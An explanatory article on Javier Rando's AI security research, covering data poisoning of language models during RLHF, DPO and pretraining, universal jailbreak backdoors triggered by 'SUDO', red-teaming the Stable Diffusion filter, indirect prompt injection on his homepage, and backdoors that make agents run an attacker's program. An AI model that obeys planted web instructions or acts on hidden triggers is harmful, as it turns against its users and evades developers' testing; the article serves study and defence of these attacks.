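# Javier Rando on data poisoning, jailbreaks and red-teaming language models

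## Who is Javier Rando, and what does he study?

Javier Rando is a computer security researcher who studies how attackers can compromise large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of his papers cover attacks on the data a model learns from, and others cover attacks through what people type into a finished model. He did his doctoral research at ETH Zurich under Florian Tramèr, who leads the university's SPY Lab, and has since joined Anthropic, which develops Claude. He wrote nearly all of his papers with co-authors, most often Tramèr.

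Rando studied data science at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona and moved to ETH Zurich in 2021 for a master's degree in computer science. His CV, which uses his full surname, Rando Ramirez, lists two research projects from that degree. One used language models to model passwords. The other, with Tramèr, was on poisoning the human feedback that developers use to train chatbots, and it grew into his best-known early paper. He also visited He He's group at New York University to work on truthfulness in language models. The full-time part of that visit ran from March to July 2023, according to an older version of his homepage. He began his doctorate that autumn. In the summer of 2024 he interned on Meta's GenAI Safety & Trust team, where he worked on poisoning the first stage of training.

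It is less clear when Rando moved to Anthropic. On a later homepage, whose newest listed papers are from 2025, he describes himself as a safety researcher there who is still "finishing" his PhD, but he gives no starting date. By October 2025 he was listing both Anthropic and ETH Zurich as affiliations on papers such as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. ETH Zurich's repository page for him, *Javier Rando Ramirez*, lists eight works but no doctoral thesis, so neither that page nor his own site confirms that he has finished his PhD.

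### How a language model is made, and who supplies the data

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and different people supply the data for each one. In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over enough text produces a model that can continue almost any document. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pretraining data as trillions of tokens of uncurated text scraped from the web. Souly and colleagues followed a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, which comes to 260 billion tokens even for a modest model with 13 billion parameters.

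Anyone who publishes on the web could supply pretraining data, so an attacker needs no access to the developer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) cites computer vision work that put the cost of poisoning a web-scale image model at $60, by editing public content that ends up in the training set.

A pretrained model continues text but is bad at conversation. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually beginning with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token training on example conversations of the kind the developer wants. Developers often get these examples from outside contractors. An attacker could in principle get hired as one, though Souly and colleagues note that there is much less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to tamper with the web.

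Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. It has three steps, which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out formally:

1. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, for instance the less harmful. Each judgement yields a triple: the prompt *p*, the chosen answer *x*⁺ and the rejected answer *x*⁻.
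2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model *r*, to predict these judgements. It outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer, and training pushes it towards *r*(*p*, *x*⁺) > *r*(*p*, *x*⁻). In the usual version, the gap between the two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first answer.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty typically keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

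A malicious annotator can write unusual prompts and deliberately choose the wrong answers, and the reward model will learn from those choices along with everyone else's. Casper and colleagues raised this possibility in July 2023 but said its feasibility was unclear. They also warned that cost pressure could lead companies to take feedback freely from users, which would let more people attempt the attack.

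Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an alternative that uses the same pairs of answers but no reward model. It trains the language model directly to raise the probability of *x*⁺ relative to *x*⁻, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Annotators still supply the data, so an attacker has a similar opportunity to corrupt it, and a dishonest label goes through one fewer training step before it affects the final model.

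*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes these stages by the access an attacker needs. Anyone on the web can reach pretraining data, while attacks on later stages assume access to some part of the training pipeline. The distinction is less sharp if a company trains on feedback from ordinary users. But it explains why pretraining attracts so much concern, since pretraining uses the most data and developers have the least control over who wrote it.

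### Attacks on training data and attacks on prompts

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by inserting or altering examples in its training data. Attackers often use it to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a word or string they chose, called the trigger. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, without any change to the training data.

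Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot never to reveal how films end. A user who gets an ending out of it by wrapping the question in a story has jailbroken it. The jailbreak doesn't change the model, so the next user has to coax it again. Now suppose that, a year earlier, someone had published web pages in which the word "marzipan" always came just before a film's ending, and the developer's web crawler had collected them. If the poisoning worked, anyone who typed "marzipan" could get the ending. The chatbot would still refuse without that word, so a tester who didn't know it would find nothing wrong.

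Backdoors are hard to catch because ordinary evaluations measure behaviour on ordinary inputs, which don't contain the trigger. Data poisoning can also be used to jailbreak a model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested whether a malicious annotator could plant a trigger that makes a model comply with any harmful request, including kinds of request absent from the poisoned examples.

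Whether such an attack is worth worrying about depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Souly and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples in any way and wants a working backdoor, but also wants the model to behave normally without the trigger so that nobody notices. A threat model in which the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data demands far more of the attacker when the model is large. Much of Rando's work on pretraining concerns this difference. With Souly and colleagues, he found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they trained.

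Javier Rando works on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. He explains why on his profile page, *Javier Rando*, at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He says safety tests should look for a model's worst behaviour and adapt to the system they are testing, because he expects the worst cases to matter most.

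Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking, and Anwar and colleagues distinguish them by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user gets around restrictions set by the model's creator. In direct prompt injection, the user gets around restrictions set by a company that has built an application on the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls material the model reads while working for somebody else, such as a web page or an email.

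Rando's homepage includes a joke version of indirect prompt injection. Under the heading "For Language Models", a paragraph praises him extravagantly and advises recommending him for any job in AI. He asks visitors to tell him if a model with web access does anything funny with it. The text on his older homepage looked more like a real attack, with a fake system instruction telling the model to talk about him in the style of a drunk pirate. If a user only asked a chatbot to look up Rando's research and it replied in that style, whoever wrote the web page would have taken over part of the conversation.

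This can work because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the web page as one run of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data. The same page could also end up in a pretraining crawl, where it would count as attempted data poisoning, though a single page would have little effect.

### The Stable Diffusion filter

Rando's first prominent red-teaming study was about an image generator's safety filter. In August 2022, Stability AI publicly released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions, with a filter meant to block explicit ones. The filter's code was public, but the developers had not documented how it worked or what it blocked. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked this out from the code. The paper won a best paper award at a workshop on machine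 learning safety that year.

The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and captions into vectors (long lists of numbers) so that a picture and a fitting caption end up close together. After Stable Diffusion makes a picture, CLIP converts it into a vector, and the filter compares this with 17 stored vectors, each representing a forbidden concept. It uses cosine similarity, which is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. If the similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image. Three more vectors represent "special care" concepts, and a picture close to any of these makes the filter stricter on all 17.

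The developers had stored only the vectors and withheld the words behind them, so the researchers ran long lists of likely words through CLIP and looked for matches, much as one recovers a weak password from its scrambled form by trying a dictionary. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 were sexual. The filter had no concept for violence or gore, which explained why the team could easily generate violent images. Sexual images could also pass if they contained enough unrelated detail to move their vectors away from the forbidden concepts.

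The filter also blocked harmless images. It stopped 8 of 15 attempts to generate a picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or "a man". Fifteen attempts is a small sample, and the researchers did not claim to have tested the filter exhaustively. The finding that the filter had no concept for violence is better supported, because it comes from the list of concepts they recovered. After publication, they learned that a plain list of the concepts already existed in an obscure repository of LAION, a group that builds open datasets, which confirmed that their method had worked.

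Rando and colleagues based their main lesson on a long-standing principle of computer security, that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows its design. They asked developers to document their safety measures, publish known failures and name a contact for people who find new ones. The team had informed Stable Diffusion's developers, who conceded that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the words it checks for to spare users explicit material. Rando and colleagues called this a valid point but thought the secrecy did more harm than good, because people building applications on Stable Diffusion could not know that the filter let violence through and so had no reason to add their own protection.

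### Two surveys of open problems

Rando also contributed to two large surveys, neither of which he led. Stephen Casper and Xander Davies were the central writers and organisers of the 2023 survey of RLHF, and Rando was one of 25 people credited with helping to write and plan it. The survey sorts the problems of RLHF into those that better practice could fix and those that no form of RLHF could fully solve. Poisoning by individual annotators is in the first group. The second group includes the problem that people can be misled. RLHF rewards whatever annotators approve of, so a model can earn reward by sounding confident when it is wrong. The survey recommends that companies which crowdsource their examples disclose what they did to prevent poisoning.

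Usman Anwar led the 2024 survey *Foundational Challenges*, which lists Rando as one of fourteen major contributors. It describes 18 challenges and poses more than 200 research questions, each meant to be about enough work for a dissertation. One challenge is that researchers poorly understand how vulnerable language models are to poisoning and backdoors. Evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison was thin and partly contradictory. Nobody had yet demonstrated a successful poisoning of a language model's pretraining data, which the survey attributed to cost, estimating that training even the smallest Llama 2 model would take about $300,000. As a cheaper alternative, it proposed continuing the training of models whose intermediate versions are public. It also suggested that developers add some harmless poison to their own data and check whether it affects the model.

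Rando's next work largely followed the questions in that chapter: what share of the data an attacker must control, whether the timing of the poison matters, and whether a backdoor planted early survives the later stages of training. Within months, Zhang and colleagues took up the last question by pretraining models from scratch, and found that three of their four attacks left a measurable effect after post-training. Rando's study with Souly and colleagues challenged the first question's assumption that the share of the data is the right thing to measure.

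### What he works on now

Rando's later homepage lists four current interests: data poisoning for frontier models (the most capable ones), red-teaming at scale, the emerging offensive capabilities of language models, and the security of agents. His older page had a broader list, which included the effects of language models on human behaviour and the oversight of superintelligent systems. His stated interests have since become more focused on security.

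Rando organised a large red-teaming competition with Edoardo Debenedetti, Daniel Paleka and others at a 2024 security conference. Teams hid a secret in a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it, and built defences around it. Other teams then tried to extract the secret. According to the abstract in ETH Zurich's repository, attackers got past every defence at least once, and the organisers released more than 137,000 of the resulting conversations. Rando is nonetheless sceptical about much research of this sort. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that the move to language models has left the field with problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve.

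Rando also studies models' offensive capabilities, meaning the attacks they could carry out themselves. He co-authored AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark that measures how well models can break published defences without human help.

Agents are language models that can take actions, such as running code or using websites. The attacks described above have more direct consequences for agents, because an agent that follows a planted instruction may run a program or send private data to a stranger, while a chatbot would only produce a strange answer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* extends the work on pretraining to agents and examines whether text planted on the web can still cause a harmful action after all of an agent's later training.

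## Can someone who labels training data plant a hidden jailbreak?

A malicious annotator can plant a hidden jailbreak in a chatbot, but in the first experiment to show this, the attacker had to control about 5% of the comparisons used for safety training. Rando and Tramèr published the result at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. They call the attack a universal jailbreak backdoor because it works for any harmful request. They compare it to "sudo", the Unix command that lets a user override the computer's restrictions, and they usually used the word SUDO as the trigger. Earlier attacks on language models had narrower aims, such as making a model write negatively about one chosen subject.

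### The attack

The attacker writes harmful requests, as honest annotators do, but ends them with the trigger and picks the more harmful of two answers instead of the safer one. Once the chatbot is public, the attacker can add the trigger to any request.

For this to work, the reward model has to learn two opposite preferences. Let *p* be a prompt, *t* the trigger, *s* a safe answer and *h* a harmful one. A successfully poisoned reward model *r* satisfies both of these:

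- *r*(*p*, *s*) > *r*(*p*, *h*)
- *r*(*p* + *t*, *h*) > *r*(*p* + *t*, *s*)

The first inequality also holds for an unpoisoned reward model, so preserving it keeps the attack hidden. The second reverses the ranking when the trigger is present.

The chatbot then has to learn the behaviour from the reward model. Rando and Tramèr used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Leaving out a smaller term, PPO maximises *r*(*p*, *x*) − β·KL, where *x* is the chatbot's own answer, KL measures how far the chatbot has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for drifting. They suspected that this stage would make the backdoor universal. Supervised fine-tuning gives a model fixed answers to copy, whereas in reinforcement learning the chatbot generates its own, and a poisoned reward model can give a high score to any harmful answer that follows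 the trigger, whatever the topic. Complying with everything after the trigger then earns more reward than memorising replies to a few prompts.

### Poisoning the reward model

Rando and Tramèr simulated malicious annotators by altering a random share of the 42,537 comparisons in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's published preference dataset. In each altered comparison, they added the trigger and swapped the labels. They trained reward models from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, Meta's openly available language model. Accuracy here means how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the original annotator considered safer.

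| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

A rate of 0.5% (misprinted once in the paper as 0.05%) is only 212 comparisons. That was enough to lower the 7B model's accuracy to 42.5% with the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed normal. The attack on the reward model also worked with six other triggers, including a row of question marks and a one-token string.

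With 0.5% of the data poisoned, however, the reversal is far from complete. Random guessing would give 50%, so a reward model at 42.5% ranks the harmful answer above the safe one only somewhat more than half the time. A complete reversal would give about 26%, because the model matches the annotators' choices only about 74% of the time even without the trigger. The 7B model comes close to 26% when 5% of the data is poisoned, which is also the rate at which the backdoor began to appear in the chatbot.

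### Poisoning the chatbot

To test the finished chatbots, Rando and Tramèr collected answers to 224 prompts, each with and without the trigger. A reward model trained on clean data then scored the answers for harmfulness, without seeing the trigger. With one pass of PPO over randomly poisoned data, the backdoor appeared only once the poisoning rate reached 5%, or about 2,127 comparisons, ten times as many as it took to disrupt the reward model. The threshold was the same for both model sizes, and the effect was stronger at 10%, or 4,253 comparisons. In one example from the paper, a user asks whether to run over a person blocking their car. With the trigger added, the 13B model poisoned at 5% answered yes, while the one poisoned at 4% responded with a request to repeat the question.

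Without the trigger, average harmlessness scores stayed the same as poisoning increased. But these scores don't measure whether an answer is useful. In the printed samples, both chatbots poisoned at 10% answered some trigger-free prompts with only an ellipsis, which is harmless but might make a tester suspicious.

Rando and Tramèr found two ways to plant a backdoor by poisoning 3% of the data, or about 1,276 comparisons. One was to poison only the most harmful conversations about murder. The trigger then worked well on that topic but poorly on others. The other was to run PPO over the data twice, although the backdoor was weaker than the one at 5%. They took this as evidence that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. But the dataset stayed the same size, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the rate from that of the number of distinct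 poisoned examples. Rando's later work on pretraining did separate them.

They also trained 7B models with supervised fine-tuning alone, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. The backdoor did not generalise to new prompts, which supported their view that reinforcement learning made the backdoor universal.

### Is RLHF robust?

Rando and Tramèr concluded that RLHF might be inherently robust to small amounts of poisoned data, and they called the poisoning rates needed to corrupt the final model "likely impractical". They suggested that RLHF can tolerate some dishonest labels because it already has to cope with honest annotators who often disagree.

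Two of their assumptions made the attack easier. They used the same prompts to train the reward model and to run PPO, so the chatbot practised on prompts that contained the trigger. They also assumed nobody checks the labels. A developer who used fresh prompts for PPO or audited its annotators could be harder to attack than their results suggest. Searching the data for harmful content would not help, because safety datasets are supposed to contain it.

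A third limitation is that the answers in Anthropic's dataset came from other models, so Rando and Tramèr could not write prompts aimed at the weaknesses of the model they were attacking. A real annotator who sees the model's current answers might do better than they did by choosing examples at random.

Attackers can also exploit the feedback a chatbot's users give. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack by an ordinary user who can only write prompts and rate the replies. The user can't supply a harmful answer, so they have to get the model to produce the text they want and then rate it highly.

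A later test on newer models supports the view that poisoning the reward model is a weak attack on its own. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, used the same Anthropic data with Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model. Poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect on the final chatbot. The attack worked only when they also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning stage, and even then it failed on the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The paper is unclear about this last result, because it labels its detailed results for the attack as coming from the 1.7B model, yet those results show the combined attack succeeding.

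The choice of trigger may explain part of the difference from the original result. Sanderson and colleagues used an ordinary English sentence, which stands out less than SUDO. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) found that triggers that clash with the surrounding text tend to work better. The researchers trained Llama-3 8B to mention Tesla whenever a trigger appeared. The attack success rate was about 6% with the trigger "What do you think?" and 97% with SUDO.

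Rando and Tramèr's finding about supervised fine-tuning looks less general than it did in 2023. Sanderson and colleagues replaced refusals with harmful answers in 90 of their 4,500 refusal examples (2%), and the fine-tuned model then complied with more than 90% of new harmful requests that contained the trigger. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore plant a broad jailbreak backdoor with suitable examples. But clean preference training afterwards, with either PPO or DPO, cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

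### Preference training without a reward model

DPO appears easier to poison. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested the attack on three models of about 7 billion parameters. When they chose pairs at random, they still needed to poison 4–5% of the data. They then trained a model on clean data, found the pairs where it had learned the strongest preference for the safe answer, and poisoned those. After five passes over the data, poisoning 0.5% this way made Llama 2 about as harmful as poisoning 4% at random when GPT-4 rated the answers, but somewhat less harmful when a clean reward model scored them.

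An ordinary annotator would struggle to select pairs this way, because it requires access to the model and the whole dataset. Selecting them using a different model may not help much either, as the most useful pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models. Rando and Tramèr had tried a similar method against PPO, picking the pairs with the largest gap in reward, but Pathmanathan and colleagues note that it did not improve the attack.

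Sanderson and colleagues needed less poisoned data, even with random selection. Poisoning 2% of the preference pairs gave them a fully effective backdoor through DPO alone, and 1% was enough if they also poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples in fine-tuning. They present this as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% between two stages, but the two datasets differ greatly in size. Half a percent is about 22 refusal examples but over 200 preference pairs, so an attacker who can reach both stages needs even fewer poisoned examples than the percentages suggest.

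Other preference-training methods offer limited protection. Baumann (2024), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, tried the universal backdoor on DPO and three alternatives and questioned the robustness of all four. Fu and colleagues compared five methods using a different attack, which makes answers less helpful or more harmful when the trigger appears. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO meant to reduce overfitting, was the most resistant and cut the average damage from 30 points to 23. A variant designed to tolerate wrong labels cut it only to 29. Across 22 models, they also found that larger models were not reliably better protected.

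DPO can also teach a model a poisoned preference without fully changing what it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test in which 10% of the pairs favoured answers negative about AI. After training, a Qwen model preferred the attacker's answer on 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, up from 1.3%, but the attack had only limited success on new prompts. Rando and Tramèr saw a similar gap between corrupting a reward model and corrupting a chatbot.

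### The competition to find the triggers

If developers can't keep poison out of their data, they might still find the backdoor in the finished model. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on this problem, held at that year's SaTML security conference. The organisers poisoned five copies of LLaMA-2 7B at a rate of 25%, each with a different trigger. Entrants received the models, clean training data, starter code and a clean reward model to measure harmfulness. For each model, they had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. Each token could be any of about 32,000, so entrants couldn't try every combination. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

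Twelve teams made valid submissions. The score was the sum of the five models' average rewards, with lower scores for more harmful answers. The total was 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers. The winning team lowered it to −33.4, about nine tenths of the way to the real triggers' score, and the next two teams scored −29.7 and −20.4. The runner-up recovered one trigger exactly and missed another by only an exclamation mark.

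The top two teams had help that a real defender would probably lack. All five models were trained from the same base model on mostly the same data, so the clearest differences between them came from their triggers. Both teams compared the vectors that the models use to represent each token and looked for tokens whose vectors had moved unusually far. For four of the five models, this narrowed the search from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that developers are unlikely to have such a set of models. The poisoning rate was also five times what the original attack needed, and they leave open whether the methods would work at lower rates. They also write that security competitions take a lot of work and that their value to research is uncertain.

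For one model, the winners found a string that produced more harmful answers than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it. The string works as an attack, but it wouldn't tell a developer what the attacker had planted. Hughes, Xing and colleagues ran into this problem on a larger scale in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*. They trained a few hundred backdoored models with supervised fine-tuning, and assumed a defender who has the model and knows what behaviour to look for but cannot see the training data. A standard method for optimising prompts never recovered the planted trigger, because it kept finding generic jailbreaks. Their best method, which measures how sharply each token disrupts the parts of the model responsible for refusing, recovered it 42% of the time. They found it much easier to tell that something about a model was odd than to recover the trigger.

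### Cleaning the data

Developers who do have the training data can try to filter it, but results so far are mixed. Fu and colleagues discarded all but the 10% of preference pairs that scored best on a quality measure, which cut the damage to helpfulness on Llama-3 8B from 48 points to 8. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most filter settings found none of the poisoned examples, and the best setting missed most of them. These were supervised examples, so the result may not apply to preference pairs, but it suggests that a quality check would not necessarily stop an attack like Rando and Tramèr's.

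Another approach is to limit how much any single comparison can influence training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing or down-weighting the *K* most influential comparisons, and proves limits on the remaining error if the attacker flipped at most *K* labels. This is a natural defense against attackers who target those comparisons. But the developer has to guess *K*, and the proof covers flipped labels, whereas Rando and Tramèr's annotator also writes the prompts.

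Developers could also replace human preferences with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves no preference labels to poison. But the training prompts can still come from outside, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes planting a jailbreak backdoor by mixing poisoned examples into the data for this kind of training.

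## How many poisoned documents does it take to compromise a model in pretraining?

Yiming Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to poison language models during pretraining and then check whether the effects lasted through post-training. Zhang and Rando contributed equally. The team trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and let the attacker write 0.1% of that text. The attacker knew nothing about the model's design or post-training and could not choose when it would see the poisoned documents. The team then turned each model into a chatbot with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using only clean data.

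### Four attacks with 0.1% of the data

The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks, each on separate models.

| Attack | Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Produces gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Context extraction | Repeats private text from its prompt | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
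| Belief manipulation | Favours a chosen product or a false fact | No | Answers shifted towards the attacker's choice |
| Jailbreak | Complies with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

The gibberish attack was the strongest. It worked about as well at a poisoning rate of 0.01% and persisted at 0.001%, which is one million tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones.

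The jailbreak backdoor failed because the models had never learned it, not because safety training removed it. Even before post-training, they could not reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request with the trigger, and their output often became repetitive. Zhang and colleagues suspect that learning this behaviour takes more poisoned data than the other three, or a more capable model. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the attack would also fail on larger models trained for longer.

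They argued that an attacker could control 0.1% of a dataset in practice, citing an earlier estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the snapshots that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model, so an attacker could alter about 0.28% of that dataset (the paper gives 0.27%).

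That estimate depends heavily on the dataset. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer open dataset. An attacker who altered every Wikipedia article would therefore still poison less than 0.1% of its documents.

### The 250-document result

In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues published a study in which they held the number of poisoned documents constant, instead of the poisoning rate, and varied the amount of clean data. Rando designed and ran the main pretraining experiments, with advice from Carlini and Erik Jones. Souly ran most of the other experiments.

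The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models. Each poisoned document contained an excerpt of ordinary text, the trigger SUDO and a long run of random tokens.

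The researchers measured success with perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability that a language model assigns to a typical token. A perplexity of 100 means that the model gave a typical token a probability of about 1%, so gibberish scores very high. They had each model continue 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexities. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

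The charts in Anthropic's summary of the study show that 250 documents did not affect all model sizes equally. The smallest model ended with an increase of about 240, while the larger ones were mostly between 400 and 500. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460. If the poisoning rate determined the effect, the smallest model should have been the most affected, because poison made up the largest share of its data.

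The arithmetic for the 13-billion-parameter model shows how much the choice of measure matters:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens on average = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion training tokens ≈ 0.00016%
- 0.1% of 260 billion = 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 such documents

An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would therefore have to write about 620 times as many documents. The earlier study's results fit the lower figure. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect with one million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000, and Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 but not with 168,000 (100 documents). The two studies used different documents, so the comparison is rough.

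### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the data. The backdoor worked about equally well in models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the poisoning rate.

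The poison was less efficient when Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its parameters. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. An attacker whose documents are scattered through a huge dataset would get those separate updates automatically.

They then tested supervised fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned ones they needed. They fitted this formula to the results, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the poison count:

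success rate ≈ 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

According to the formula, if the dataset is a hundred times larger, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results. They found a similar pattern when they planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. At all three dataset sizes, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

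### Why the count could matter more than the rate

A likely explanation is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model few examples of normal text following it and does little to weaken its link to the gibberish. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) supports this with a fine-tuning experiment in which a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion.

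The poisoning rate does matter for damage to a model's general quality, because clean and poisoned documents then affect the same predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raises perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ approximately followed a power law, Δ ≈ *Cε*^*a*, where *ε* is the poisoning rate and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained.

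Later fine-tuning experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not that the same number is needed in every case. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to make hidden tool calls, varying the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000. The researchers varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so this was a narrower test than the one by Souly and colleagues.

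The quantity of clean data often matters little, but clean data that resembles the poisoned data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning with 600 poisoned examples meant to make a model adopt a persona when the name Michael appears. With up to 1,000 similar clean examples added, the persona appeared at most 8.3% of the time. With 20,000, it appeared 72% of the time in one model and 77% in another. When the clean examples were general instructions instead, the persona almost never appeared.

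### Does this contradict the RLHF result?

Rando and Tramèr had suggested that the poisoning rate mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts a model saw, because two passes over data poisoned at 3% worked less well than one pass at 5%.

That doesn't conflict with the later result, because repeating an example is different from adding a new one. Two passes at 3% showed the model 2,552 poisoned comparisons but only 1,276 different ones, against 2,127 in the single pass at 5%. The number of distinct examples therefore explains the earlier result just as well as the poisoning rate does. But Souly and colleagues did not test RLHF, and an RLHF reward model might respond differently. To settle the question, researchers would need to keep the poisoned comparisons fixed and add more clean ones.

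### Would the backdoor survive later training?

Souly and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that they did not test whether their 250-document backdoor survives realistic post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* nonetheless cites the study as evidence that such backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

Some of their own results suggest otherwise. The language-switching backdoor faded slowly as they continued pretraining on clean data. They also simulated safety training with German questions answered in English, which brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples cut it to below 30%. This remedy was unusually direct because the examples taught the model not to answer in German. Ordinary post-training contains nothing so specific about gibberish, which may be why the backdoor Zhang and colleagues planted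 persisted.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a harder test. Xinyan Hu and Pingbang Hu led the project, and Rando was one of three advisers. The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them as agents with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program.

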